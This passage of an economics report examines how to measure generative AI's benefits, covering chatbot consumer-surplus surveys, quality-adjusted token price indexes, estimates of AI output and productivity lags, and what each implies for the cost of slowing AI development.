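| Consumer surplus per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

For 2026, 115.33 million users × $124.50 per month × 12 months = $172.3 billion. Of the $56 billion increase, about $31 billion comes from the higher valuation at the original number of users and $20 billion from the extra users at the original valuation. The remaining $5 billion comes from applying the increase in valuation to the extra users.

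The researchers ran the survey again in July 2026. *What is generative AI worth?*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's online tracker of the results, reports that annual surplus had reached $183 billion, 58% more than a year earlier. But the average valuation had fallen slightly since March, so all of the growth since then came from new users.

For a decision about slowing AI, the change in valuations is more useful than the total, because people would keep today's chatbots during a slowdown. If better models caused the whole $26.50 rise in monthly value per user between July 2025 and March 2026, those eight months of progress were worth about $37 billion a year to the users of March 2026. That estimate is probably too high, because people were also learning to use the tools and finding new uses for them.

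Over the next four months, companies kept releasing better models, but the average user did not value AI any more highly. Perhaps people who started using it then valued it less, which would lower the average even if nobody's own valuation fell. The change may also be too small to distinguish from chance. Either way, one wave of surveys is weak evidence that value rises steadily with each new model.

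### How reliable is the $172 billion?

The gap between the median and the mean is the main reason for caution. Half of users would give up AI for a month for about $11 or less, so most of the total comes from a minority who say they would need far more. The economists report that 12% refused the top offer of $500. The method counts each of them at exactly $500, so they contribute $60 of the $124.50 mean.

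The mean is the right average for calculating a total, because a few people can get most of the value from a product. But the mean depends on the part of the curve where the survey provides the least information. For Facebook, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the median to limit the influence of extreme answers. Using the median for AI would cut the figure to $16 billion, less than a sixth of their figure for Facebook in 2017.

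Other reasonable choices also change the total:

| Assumption | Surplus per year |
|---|---|
| As published | $172 billion |
| The 12% who refused $500 value a month at $1,000 | $255 billion |
| A year is worth ten times a month, not twelve | $144 billion |
| The curve passes through 12% at $500 | about $138 billion |
| Median instead of mean | $16 billion |

The $500 cap pushes the estimate down, since some people may value a month of AI at more than that, such as a freelance programmer who would lose a $3,000 contract without it. But hypothetical answers probably push the estimate up. Nobody in this survey lost access or received any money, so a person who dislikes the idea of losing AI can refuse $500 without much thought. The economists reply that any such bias is probably similar in each wave, which makes the change over time more reliable than the level.

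The survey also measured how much money people would accept to give up a service, which is usually more than they would pay to get it. This measure would therefore probably overstate the value of a model that nobody has yet.

The effect of the one-month horizon is less clear. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that people might demand more than twelve times as much to give up AI for a year as for a month, because a month's inconvenience is easier to tolerate. But in earlier hypothetical questions about Facebook, people valued a year of access only about ten times as much as a month. People would also have more time over a year to find alternatives to AI, which could lower the amount they demand.

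The people in the survey may be unusually keen users. About a quarter had a paid subscription, including those paid for by an employer. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) estimates that about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide were paying in May 2025. The two figures cover different countries and products, but the gap is large, and regular users in the survey gave much higher valuations than occasional ones. This probably pushes the estimate up. But the final multiplication leaves out users aged 65 and over, and respondents may not have thought of the AI inside search engines and other software. Both omissions push the estimate down.

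The survey is meant to measure the value of having any chatbot at all, so an analyst can't use it to value one company's product or the loss from delaying one company's next model. If ChatGPT alone disappeared, most of its users could switch to Gemini or Claude and would lose little. The wording may also have confused some people. The question is about giving up "all AI tools" in the main text of *What is Generative AI Worth?* but "any AI tool" in the appendix's questionnaire. Anyone who thought they could keep using another chatbot would have accepted less compensation, which would lower the estimate.

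The total also leaves out AI companies' profits and any effects on people other than the user. If a student uses a chatbot to learn faster and later makes a discovery, the total excludes the benefit to everyone else. If a scammer uses one to write more convincing messages, the total excludes the harm to victims but counts the tool's value to the scammer as surplus. Some people may want AI mainly because their competitors have it, and they might be happier if nobody did. Accounting for these effects could make the total higher or lower.

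Some of the paper's figures do not agree with each other:

- The median for 2025 is $3.39 in one place and $2.27 in another. The increase to 2026 is fivefold only with the lower figure. With the higher one it is a little over threefold.
- The paper has the number of users growing by 21%, but going from 98.78 million to 115.33 million is growth of 17%.
- The July 2025 total uses the share of adults who were using AI in February, 48%. The share was 52% by May and 55% by August. Using those rates raises the 2025 total to between $126 billion and $133 billion, and cuts the growth in surplus from 48% to between 29% and 37%.
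- A curve with a median of $11.48 and a mean of $124.50 implies that about 17.5% of users would refuse $500, not 12%. If the curve is wrong at that point, the mean is probably too high.
- The economists compare the surplus with AI revenue of $14.2 billion, and conclude that consumers get most of the benefit. That figure comes from a forecast of worldwide spending, published in July 2025, so it is a rough guide to what Americans actually paid.

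Because of these issues, $172 billion is best treated as one estimate within a wide range, and the reported growth of nearly 50% in eight months is probably too high. None of them would eliminate the surplus.

### Keeping surplus out of GDP

Even if the survey were perfect, there would be good reasons not to add its results to headline GDP. The first is consistency, because GDP leaves out the consumer surplus from every product, including clean water and antibiotics, which most people would value far more than a chatbot. Adding the surplus from AI alone would make AI look more important than things people could hardly live without.

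Governments also use GDP to judge how much they can tax and borrow, and central banks use it to judge whether the economy is overheating. A person who would refuse $500 to give up a chatbot does not have an extra $500 for the government to tax. If GDP rose because people valued a free service more, it would be a worse guide to these decisions.

The estimates are also imprecise. The published estimate of AI's surplus is about 0.6% of US GDP, which is roughly $30 trillion, and the range in the table above runs from 0.05% to 0.85%. A statistical agency would have to choose between the mean and the median, and that choice alone could shift a year's measured growth by more than many of the changes policymakers care about.

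Coyle and Poquiz list other ways to value free services, such as counting what they cost to provide or using the price of a paid version. These methods avoid hypothetical questions but have other problems. For example, valuing every American user in the March survey's total at the $20 monthly subscription price gives about $28 billion a year, but most of those people have chosen not to pay $20, and a few would pay much more.

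The case for publishing estimates is still strong because a government that looks only at GDP will miss what people gain when they switch from paid products to free ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that GDP measures production and present GDP-B as an addition to it. A satellite account, a supplementary set of official statistics that leaves headline GDP unchanged, could hold such estimates. The United States already has one for unpaid household work. Paul Schreyer of the OECD regards the leisure that people get from free digital goods as household production, so estimates of its value would fit into the same framework.

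A separate account would also make overlaps easier to see. Almost half of the people in the March survey used AI for work. If a designer refuses $200 to give up a chatbot because it helps her finish more paid projects, part of the benefit is already in GDP as her extra output. An analyst who adds the whole $172 billion to GDP counts that part twice.

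## Adjusting for rapid improvement in quality

A reservation price accounts for the arrival of a new good. Chatbots have also kept improving since they arrived, often at the same $20 a month, and a price index should count each improvement as a price cut. Statisticians have had the same problem with computers for decades.

### Matched models and hedonic regression

The traditional solution is a matched-model index. A statistician picks a particular product, such as a laptop with a given processor and memory, and compares its price from month to month, so its quality can't have changed. But when the maker replaces the product, the index can miss whatever buyers gained from the switch.

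A matched-model index works well if sellers cut the prices of old models when better ones arrive, as computer makers did in the 1990s. In *A Note on the Impact of Hedonics and Computers on Real GDP*, Landefeld and Grimm (2000) report that a matched-model index of desktop computers fell 30.6% a year from late 1994 to late 1998, while an index that corrected for quality fell 31.0%. But if sellers keep old models at their launch prices until they discontinue them, a matched-model index shows no change, however good the replacements are.

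Hedonic adjustment corrects prices for quality by valuing a product's measurable characteristics. The statistician collects the prices and characteristics of many models over several periods and fits an equation such as:

ln Pᵢₜ = α + β ln Qᵢ + δₜ + εᵢₜ

Here Pᵢₜ is the price of model i in period t, and Qᵢ is a measure of its quality, such as a score on a speed test. A 1% increase in quality raises the price by about β%. The term δₜ is the change in log price since the first period for models of equal quality, so it gives the price index. The constant α sets the general level of prices, and εᵢₜ is the part of a model's price that the equation doesn't explain.

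Take a $1,000 computer that scores 100 on a speed test. A year later, its maker replaces it with one that scores 150 and also costs $1,000. If β is 0.5, a computer that fast would have cost $1,000 × 1.5^0.5 = $1,225 in the first year, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 18%:

δ = ln 1,000 − ln 1,000 − 0.5 × ln 1.5 = −0.20, and e^−0.20 = 0.82

If β were 1, the fall would be 33%. This estimate depends on how closely prices follow scores on the speed test, and it is useful only if the test measures something buyers care about.

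The US Bureau of Labor Statistics used a version with prices in dollars instead of logs. *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index* (Holdway 2001) gives the example of a $1,500 computer whose maker doubles the memory from 32 to 64 megabytes without changing the price. A regression on 685 computers from June 1999 valued memory at $1.686 per megabyte. The upgrade was therefore worth $53.95, and the quality-adjusted price fell by 3.6%, whereas the bureau would have recorded no change without the regression.

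### Computers and chips in the US accounts

Until 1985, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, held its computer price index at 100, as if computer prices never changed. That December it introduced quality-adjusted (hedonic) price indexes for processors, disk drives, printers, displays and tape drives, which it had developed with IBM. Strassner and Wasshausen (2021), in *BEA Deflators for Information and Communications Technology Goods and Services*, describe how the agency later extended quality adjustment to chips, photocopiers and some software. In the BEA's *Final sales of computers (chain-type price index)* (2026), computers of a given quality cost 126 times as much in 1985 as in 2017.

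Even large corrections for quality had a limited effect on real GDP growth. BEA's price index for personal computers fell 33.3% a year between 1995 and 1999, while the average price of a computer fell about 7.7%. The difference is a rough measure of improving quality. Landefeld and Grimm calculated that this difference added at most a quarter of a percentage point a year to real GDP growth.

*How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) compares two price indexes after chip makers mostly stopped cutting the prices of old models. Intel reduced the list price of every desktop processor it launched in 2000 and 2001 within a year, but did so for only about one in five of those launched between 2010 and 2012. From 2009 to 2013, the official index, which followed individual models, fell 6% a year, while a hedonic index based on speed tests fell 42%. After four years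 at these rates, performance that once cost $100 would cost $78 according to the official index and $11 according to the hedonic one.

The result also depended on how the economists measured quality. Clock speed, the number of basic steps a chip performs per second, stopped rising around 2004 because faster chips overheated, but Intel kept improving performance by putting several processing cores on each chip. When the economists used technical specifications such as clock speed instead of test scores, their hedonic index began to fall more slowly, much as the official one had.

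Correcting the chip index would still have left real GDP growth almost unchanged. Most chips are intermediate inputs, which other businesses use to make something else, and GDP counts only the final product. Exported and imported chips do affect GDP, but US net trade in chips was small.

Official price indexes may be further off for software. BEA has based its index for custom software largely on programmers' pay and other costs, so the index captures little of any productivity gains. Strassner and Wasshausen report experimental indexes that fell by 10% to 25% a year while the official one rose by about 1% a year. If companies use AI to write better software for themselves, a cost-based index could miss much of the improvement.

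### The price of AI tokens

Companies that build AI into their products usually pay by the token, a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) collected token prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models. They grouped the models by average score on eight benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) and tracked the cheapest model in each group. The price of a model as good as GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years.

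But buyers kept paying about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens during 2025, because they kept moving to better models. Developers of closed models, whose weights are private, mostly keep a model's launch price for as long as they sell it and often charge the same for its successor. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As with Intel's chips, a matched-model index would miss most of the improvement.

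List prices had already fallen a long way before 2025. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the median at about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 and under $0.50 in early 2026, before adjusting for quality.

### Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of AI output

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, used the OpenRouter prices to estimate how much AI the United States produces. Anton Korinek discloses that he also works at the Anthropic Institute. He did this research as a fellow of the Peterson Institute for International Economics and a professor at the University of Virginia. Patrick McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada.

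The economists began with projections of AI data centres' electricity use. They used each chip type's power draw and share of the total stock to work out how many hours the chips ran, then multiplied those hours by the lowest contract rate for renting each type.

This estimate put the value of US AI computing at $36.9 billion in 2023, $90.5 billion in 2024 and $219.2 billion in 2025, so it grew about 2.4-fold a year. The amount of computing grew faster, about 3.1-fold a year, because newer chips do more work per dollar. As a check, the economists made a separate estimate from worldwide chip sales. It roughly agreed with the first once they allowed for its wider coverage.

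AI developers use some of this computing to answer users' requests, which they call inference, and the rest for research and training new models. Little public data exists on the split, so the economists assumed that half went to each.

The quality-adjusted price index for inference tracked the price of the cheapest model in each band of benchmark performance from month to month. New bands entered the index only in the month after they appeared, so the arrival of a better model did not itself change the index. The average price per token fell by about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens of the same quality as a year earlier.

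Newer models also write longer answers. The length of responses to benchmark questions grew about 2.2-fold a year, so the price of an answer fell more slowly than the price of a token. For 2024, when spending grew 2.45-fold, the calculation is:

35 ÷ 2.2 = 15.9 times as much inference per dollar

15.9 × 2.45 = 39 times as much inference in total

The economists multiplied by growth in spending rather than growth in computing because token prices already reflect cheaper chips, which would otherwise be counted twice. For training, they multiplied the 3.1-fold growth in computing by a nearly threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, which gives about ninefold growth. The average of 39 and 9 is 24, so quality-adjusted AI production grew by almost 2,300% a year.

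They then calculated an "AI GDP". They imagine that all the data centres and AI laboratories are on an island, which sells AI services and buys electricity and labour from everyone else. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it buys:

| AI GDP, 2025 | $ billions |
|---|---|
| AI services | 164.4 |
| Training compute | 109.6 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour for AI services | −11.0 |
| Data centre labour | −0.4 |
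| Total | 250.7 |

The figure for AI services is 1.5 times the value of inference computing, a markup based on AI companies' profit margins. The total is close to the revenue of US passenger airlines. It grew by about 145% in each of 2024 and 2025, or by about 2,600% a year after adjustment for quality.

At 2023 prices, the AI output of 2025 would have cost $31 trillion, slightly more than US GDP. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices, so the figure can't measure what that output was worth to users.

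Korinek and McKelvey estimate that quality improvements in AI would have added two percentage points to US real GDP growth in 2024 and four in 2025 if they had passed directly into final output. They call this an upper bound.

The bound depends heavily on which year's prices are used to value the extra output. In 2023, AI GDP was about 0.15% of US GDP. By a rough calculation, growth of 2,600% therefore adds 3.9 points to real GDP growth in 2024 at 2023 prices, but only about 0.35 point at 2024 prices. US accounts average the two methods, which gives about two points.

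The economists do not claim that the mismeasurement of AI already has a large effect on headline GDP. They expect it to matter more if AI starts to replace human labour on a large scale.

### A much slower price index

The 39-fold estimate depends heavily on the 97% yearly fall in token prices. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much smaller fall, using 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, its matched-model index fell 7% a year and its hedonic index fell 40% a year (95% confidence interval: 10% to 59%). The hedonic index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

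If prices fall 40% a year, a dollar buys 1.7 times as much after one year, compared with 35 times as much in Korinek and McKelvey's index. With 2.4-fold growth in spending, output would then grow fourfold instead of roughly 85-fold, before any correction for longer answers.

The indexes differ partly because they use different prices. Korinek and McKelvey follow the cheapest model in each performance band, while Zhu's regression also includes expensive models. The indexes also cover different periods, with Korinek and McKelvey's estimates running from 2023 to 2025. This may matter, because even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data became only 37% to 57% cheaper a year.

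Other studies of the cheapest model at a fixed level of performance also suggest that costs have fallen rapidly. Zhu cites estimates of the yearly fall ranging from fivefold to 900-fold, including a 13-fold fall in the cost of completing a task. Zhu's own data on task costs are too limited to show whether those costs rose or fell.

However, an index that follows the cheapest model probably overstates what buyers gain. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar scores, yet closed models handled most of the tokens. Buyers may be paying for reliability, privacy, support or abilities that the benchmarks don't test. If so, treating the cheap model as a perfect substitute counts savings from a switch that many buyers would not make.

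The benchmarks are another source of error. Zhu found that six of the ten benchmarks used to link older and newer models gave suspicious results, possibly because some models had seen the questions in training. Removing the six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but it reduced the estimated price fall from 40% to 29% a year with Zhu's main method and from 59% to 32% with another. A price index depends on how much better one model is than the next, which a ranking doesn't show.

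### Why output growth is not welfare growth

Quality-adjusted output can also grow much faster than the benefit people get from it. The economics blog Conversable Economist points out, in discussing Korinek and McKelvey's results, that extra speed and power may be worth a lot up to some level and much less beyond it.

If someone pays $20 a month for an AI service that already does everything she needs, a 16-fold fall in price cuts her bill to $1.25 and saves her $18.75 a month. Another 16-fold fall the next year cuts it to 8 cents and saves her another $1.17. The index records the same proportional improvement in both years, but the second is worth only a sixteenth as much to her.

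A similar thing can happen when the price stays at $20 and the model improves. Say the old model was worth $50 a month to her and each doubling of its measured capability adds $2. A 16-fold gain is four doublings, so the new model is worth $58. Her surplus rises 27%, from $30 to $38, while the quality-adjusted output of her subscription rises 1,500%.

Some people will gain much more. A programmer whose long jobs used to fail partway through might value the old model at $50 and the new one at $500, raising his surplus from $30 to $480. His subscription adds the same amount to quality-adjusted output as that of a user who gains less, so we can't tell from the series which kind of user is more common.

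Many users also pick stronger models than their tasks need. If a company uses a top model to sort emails that a cheap one would sort equally well, measured quality goes up but the emails are no better sorted. Demirer and colleagues found that demand for capability varies widely. In late 2025, the best available model scored above 0.7 on their index, while the models used for programming averaged 0.51 and those used for translation averaged 0.32. The economists conclude that, for many purposes, a better model does not seem to be worth its higher price.

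Like chips, most AI is an intermediate input. If an insurer uses AI to process claims, the final product is insurance. Suppose AI makes up 1% of the insurer's costs. If AI became free, that alone would cut costs by only 1%. For larger gains, the insurer would have to use AI to replace other inputs or offer better insurance, and token prices do not measure those changes.

The opposite error is also possible, because people may get far more from AI than anyone pays for it, as the surveys of chatbot users suggest. Korinek and McKelvey's method has the advantage of including free services, since it starts from computing rather than revenue, but it values those services by what they cost to run.

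### Using the figures in a slowdown estimate

An analyst can use quality-adjusted prices to estimate how much people save on the things they already do with AI. Korinek and McKelvey put the value of AI services in 2024 at $68 billion. If prices then fell 16-fold, the same services would have cost about $4 billion in 2025, a saving of $64 billion, or about 0.2% of US GDP. This estimate is probably too high for existing uses, since not every buyer would switch to the cheapest equivalent model. It also leaves out new uses, which could be worth much more.

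A slowdown might not give up that saving if existing models kept getting cheaper to run. But Zhu found that the prices of models already on sale barely changed in the months when the hedonic index fell most. Nearly all of the decline came from new models, many of them small. GPT-4.1 nano accounted for about two-thirds of the fall in May 2025, and GPT-5 nano for over 40% in September.

A ban on all new models would have stopped those price falls, while a limit on only the most capable ones could have let them continue. Developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, so the difference would be smaller if they need new frontier models to make good small ones.

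An analyst can also use a quality-adjusted price index to correct a forecast of real GDP, as long as she allows for AI's role as an intermediate input. But she shouldn't use the growth of AI output as the growth of B(t), the yearly benefit of frontier progress. She also shouldn't assume that prices will keep falling at the same rate, because two months accounted for half of the total decline in Zhu's main index.

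The upper bound on GDP growth is especially easy to misuse as the cost of a year's delay. Four percentage points of a $30 trillion economy is $1.2 trillion, but that is the most AI could have added, not an estimate of what it did add. It also includes gains that came from building more data centres and making existing capabilities cheaper rather than from frontier progress.

AI GDP also doesn't measure the benefits lost to a slowdown. In 2025, $110 billion of it was spending on computing to research and train future models, and a slowdown could free some of those resources for other uses.

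## Separating late benefits from unseen benefits

A realization lag is the time before a technology's benefits exist. If a hospital buys an AI system this year but needs three years to reorganise its wards around it, patients gain little in the meantime, and the statistics correctly show little. Even a perfect price index can't record a benefit that doesn't exist yet. A recording gap consists of benefits or harms that exist but do not appear in the statistics. The tenant's letter falls into this gap because she already has it, but household consumption in GDP leaves it out.

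Weak productivity figures could mean that AI's benefits are delayed, that they are unmeasured, or that AI isn't very useful. In their work on chatbot users, Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the first two explanations both apply, since businesses need time to adapt to AI and most consumers pay little or nothing for it. The mix matters for estimating the cost of a slowdown. Counting unmeasured benefits raises the estimate of what people get from AI today. Delayed benefits don't change that estimate, but they make it a poor guide to what people will get later.

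### Dynamos and computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists call this the Solow paradox. According to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, computers' share of real US investment in equipment rose from almost zero in 1975 to more than 27% in 1996, while productivity growth stayed flat.

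Some economists thought there was no paradox to explain. One common answer, listed in Triplett's *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (1999), was that computers were still a small share of GDP and of the capital stock. If so, even very productive computers could not have changed the totals much.

The economic historian Paul David suggested in 1990 that it was too early to tell whether computers would raise productivity, and compared them with electric motors. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of his paper, the first central power stations opened in 1881, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and had little effect on manufacturing productivity until the early 1920s.

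Factory owners had good reasons to wait before switching to electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners first added electric motors that each turned a section of shafting for a group of machines, but this saved little. If a factory kept the old engine and belts as spare capacity, it had more capital but not much more output, so its measured productivity fell.

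The large savings came from giving every machine its own motor. Builders could then put up lighter, single-storey factories. Managers could arrange machines in the order materials moved through the plant, and alter one department without stopping the others. But this usually required a new building, and few owners would scrap one that still worked.

*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that total factor productivity (TFP) in US manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Over that last decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80%. Over longer periods the change was smaller but still large, with manufacturing output per hour of labour growing by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% after (Devine, 1983).

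Electricity was not the only cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and by the 1920s industrial wages had risen 50% to 70% relative to prices in a decade, so employers became choosier about hiring and workers changed jobs less. David linked about half of the acceleration to the growth in electric motors. He also thought the statistics had missed some of electricity's benefits, such as the quality of new goods, so even this classic case of delayed benefits included some that went unmeasured.

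The benefits of computers came sooner. US productivity growth nearly doubled in the second half of the 1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessor. Much of the improvement came from retailers that used computers to reorganise deliveries and stock, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

These precedents are weak evidence that AI will follow the same course, because both are successes that historians picked out afterwards. A technology that never pays off also starts with years of weak statistics. The timing may also differ, since a company can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, much faster than it can build a factory. But David pointed out that a company's data and routines don't wear out as buildings do, so age never forces anyone to replace them.

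### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses across the economy, can lower measured productivity before raising it. A firm that adopts AI may have to retrain staff, clean up its data and redesign how it operates. These changes create lasting value, as building a warehouse does, but the national accounts mostly do not record them as investment. The accounts include the hours employees spend making the changes but not the resulting asset. Later, the accounts include the extra output but not the asset that helped produce it.

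Suppose an insurer has 100 employees, each of whom does $100,000 worth of claims work a year. Ten of them spend year 1 preparing the company's records and procedures for an AI system instead of handling claims. In year 2 they return to claims, and the new procedures add $1.1 million to output before becoming obsolete.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded output | $10.0m | $9.0m | $11.1m |
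| Hidden investment | $0 | $1.0m | $0 |
| Services of hidden capital | $0 | $0 | $1.1m |
| Measured productivity | 100 | 90 | 111 |
| True productivity | 100 | 100 | 100 |

True productivity includes the hidden investment as an output in year 1 and the services of the hidden capital as an input in year 2. Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 23%, although the insurer was equally efficient throughout and simply made an investment that returned 10%. An analyst who looked only at year 2 would credit AI with a gain of $1.1 million and overlook the $1 million the company gave up to get it.

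For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in an earlier version of *The Productivity J-Curve*, write the error in growth as:

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (k × growth of hidden capital) − (i × growth of hidden investment)

Here k is the value of hidden capital's services and i is hidden investment, both as shares of recorded output. Early on, hidden investment grows much faster than the stock of hidden capital, so measured growth is too low. Once hidden investment levels off, the stock keeps growing, and measured growth is too high. If the two eventually grow at the same rate, the error in measured growth disappears even though hidden investment continues.

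Consider a case where k and i are both 2%. If hidden investment grows by 40% in a year and hidden capital grows by 10%, measured TFP growth is 0.6 percentage points too low. If hidden investment growth later drops to 5% while hidden capital grows by 15%, measured TFP growth is 0.2 points too high. An analyst who kept adding 0.6 points would then increase the error.

The economists used share prices to look for hidden capital. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets, the difference may be the value of its training, data and procedures. In the 2018 version, each dollar of research and development capital was associated with about two to three dollars of market value. But companies had increased their research spending so steadily that correcting for it barely changed growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

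For software and hardware, the economists lacked similar data on individual firms, so they assumed $10 of market value for each dollar of investment, a little below an earlier estimate of about $12. On that assumption, software was making measured TFP growth 0.86 point too low by the end of 2016. Hardware had also made measured growth too low at first, but hardware investment had since slowed, and it was now making measured growth about 0.2 point too high.

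In the published version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US total factor productivity (TFP) was 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017, down from 22% in the 2018 version. They put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004, which implies that official TFP growth was about 0.3 percentage points a year too low between 2004 and 2017. They found that AI's own effect was small but growing.

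This correction does not explain why productivity growth slowed after 2004. In the 2018 version, measured TFP growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–17, and corrected growth fell by more, from 2.53% to 0.85%.

Share prices are also an imperfect guide to hidden capital, because they reflect monopoly profits and investors' hopes as well as useful assets. AI and technology companies accounted for about three-quarters of the 2025 gains in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, according to Coyle's column in the Gulf Times. If investors are too optimistic about AI, estimates of hidden capital based on share prices will be too high.

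### The figures for 2025 and 2026

US labour productivity is growing at about its long-run average. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947.

These figures can change a lot after publication. The agency first estimated annualised growth in the third quarter at 3.6%, then raised its estimate to 4.9%. Earlier in the year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had reduced its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which raised productivity growth without any change in output.

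Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) has been weaker. It fell from 1.6% in 2023 and 1.5% in 2024 (St. Louis Fed, FRED data series *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*) to 0.8% in 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Total Factor Productivity*, 2026). Poleg's chart *Total factor productivity, utilization-adjusted* runs to June 2026 and shows no sustained acceleration.

Capital grew by 2.7% in 2025 and labour by only 1.1%, so part of the rise in output per hour came from giving workers more equipment. Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026), in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, find no strong evidence yet that a period of rapid productivity growth has begun, but they note that the figures were similarly mixed in the early 1990s, before the last surge. Fortune (2026) quotes their warning that such periods are usually obvious only in hindsight.

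Hidden investment could be holding down measured TFP growth. To reduce measured growth by half a point in a $30 trillion economy, hidden investment would have to rise by about $150 billion in a year, ignoring the services of hidden capital already in use. At $100,000 per worker, that is a year's work for 1.5 million people, or about 1% of the US workforce. That much extra training and reorganisation is plausible, but these productivity figures can't show whether it happened. Hidden investment would also have to rise by a similar amount the next year to have the same effect.

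The accounts do record spending on data centres. The Economist cites an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that such spending and related investment produced about 90% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. So GDP can grow quickly because companies are building AI infrastructure, before many people benefit from using AI.

AI's direct effect on work was probably still small in 2025. According to The Economist, 41% of US workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier, but only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day. The share of work hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025.

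Experiments have found large gains on individual tasks. ChatGPT cut the time people took on writing tasks by nearly 40% in one study, and AI raised consultants' productivity by 12% to 25% in another. A broader review found average gains of 15% to 30% in real workplaces. Multiplying that range by the increase in hours gives:

(5.7% − 4.1%) × 15% to 30% = 0.24% to 0.48%

The Economist concludes that AI added about 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth over the year, and considers even this almost certainly too generous because the estimate assumes that workers turn all the time they save into extra output. An employee who finishes a report two hours early may take a longer lunch, which is a real benefit that GDP misses. Recorded output is the same if she spends the two hours correcting a colleague's AI-written memo, but then there is no benefit.

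The same article reports that executives use AI for about 1.5 hours a week, and that nine in ten senior managers see no measurable improvement in labour productivity. One reason may be that speeding up one task often just shifts the delay to the next. If claims handlers draft letters twice as fast but the same supervisor has to approve them, customers may wait just as long. Profits are an even less reliable sign of benefits than productivity, because competing insurers with the same AI may pass their savings on to customers.

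Research could run into the same problem. If AI helps scientists come up with hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, testing becomes the bottleneck.

An untested hypothesis is at best a late benefit, and a model that only produces more hypotheses adds to the backlog waiting to be tested. A model could still help by producing hypotheses that are more likely to be right. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a month would make twice as many discoveries with the same equipment if its success rate rose from one in twenty to one in ten.

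### What each explanation implies for a delay

Suppose new frontier models will eventually bring benefits of $100 billion a year, but GDP will show only $10 billion a year for the first five years. There could be a recording gap, with the full $100 billion there from the start. Or there could be a lag, with benefits of only $10 billion a year until year 6. At a 5% discount rate, a one-year slowdown would cost:

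| Why GDP shows only $10 billion at first | Present value of the loss |
|---|---|
| Recording gap | $95 billion |
| Lag, and the slowdown postpones the whole path | $77 billion |
| Lag, and the full benefits start in year 6 anyway | $10 billion |

A lag alone reduces the loss from delay by only about a fifth, because the slowdown still postpones the large benefits and people only feel the loss later. The loss falls much further if something other than the model determines when the large benefits begin. In the last row, companies need until year 6 to reorganise, so a model that arrives a year late is still in time.

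This depends on whether companies can prepare without the new model. A hospital can tidy its records and decide who checks an AI system's advice while it uses existing models. Training staff on a system nobody has seen would be harder. If most of the preparation has to wait for the model, the second row is more accurate.

Companies also prepare for models they expect. An insurer might spend $50 million redesigning its claims department because it expects a model next year that can handle a whole claim. If a slowdown is announced before the work starts, the insurer may postpone it, which would delay the benefits. If it has already spent the money, the new procedures may sit partly idle. At a 10% return, a wholly idle year would cost it $5 million. A pause with no end date could do more damage than a fixed one, since some companies would cancel their plans.

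The opposite response is also possible, because companies that were waiting for the next model might stop waiting. Evidence on how many people use AI does not show which response would be more common. Surveys of companies' investment plans before and after a slowdown is announced would be more informative.

The first year's statistics could mislead if companies do cut back on preparation. Moving the insurer's ten employees from preparation back to claims would raise recorded output by $1 million at once, and the loss would come later. A government that judged a slowdown by first-year GDP might conclude that the slowdown had cost nothing.

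### Tests that could tell them apart

People would miss benefits they already have, and the chatbot surveys rely on this. The $172 billion estimate is very uncertain, but it is evidence that some benefits to consumers go unrecorded. The surveys provide little information about benefits that have yet to arrive, because people can't miss what they haven't had. Time-use records could extend the test to workplaces by showing whether employees who finish early do more work, rest, or correct mistakes.

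If AI's benefits lag behind its adoption, firms that redesigned their work around AI should later pull ahead of firms that only bought subscriptions. David and Wright found a similar pattern for electricity. Industries that electrified more also had larger increases in output per unit of capital, and the link strengthened during the 1920s. The comparison is not conclusive, because well-managed firms may be better at adopting technology and at everything else.

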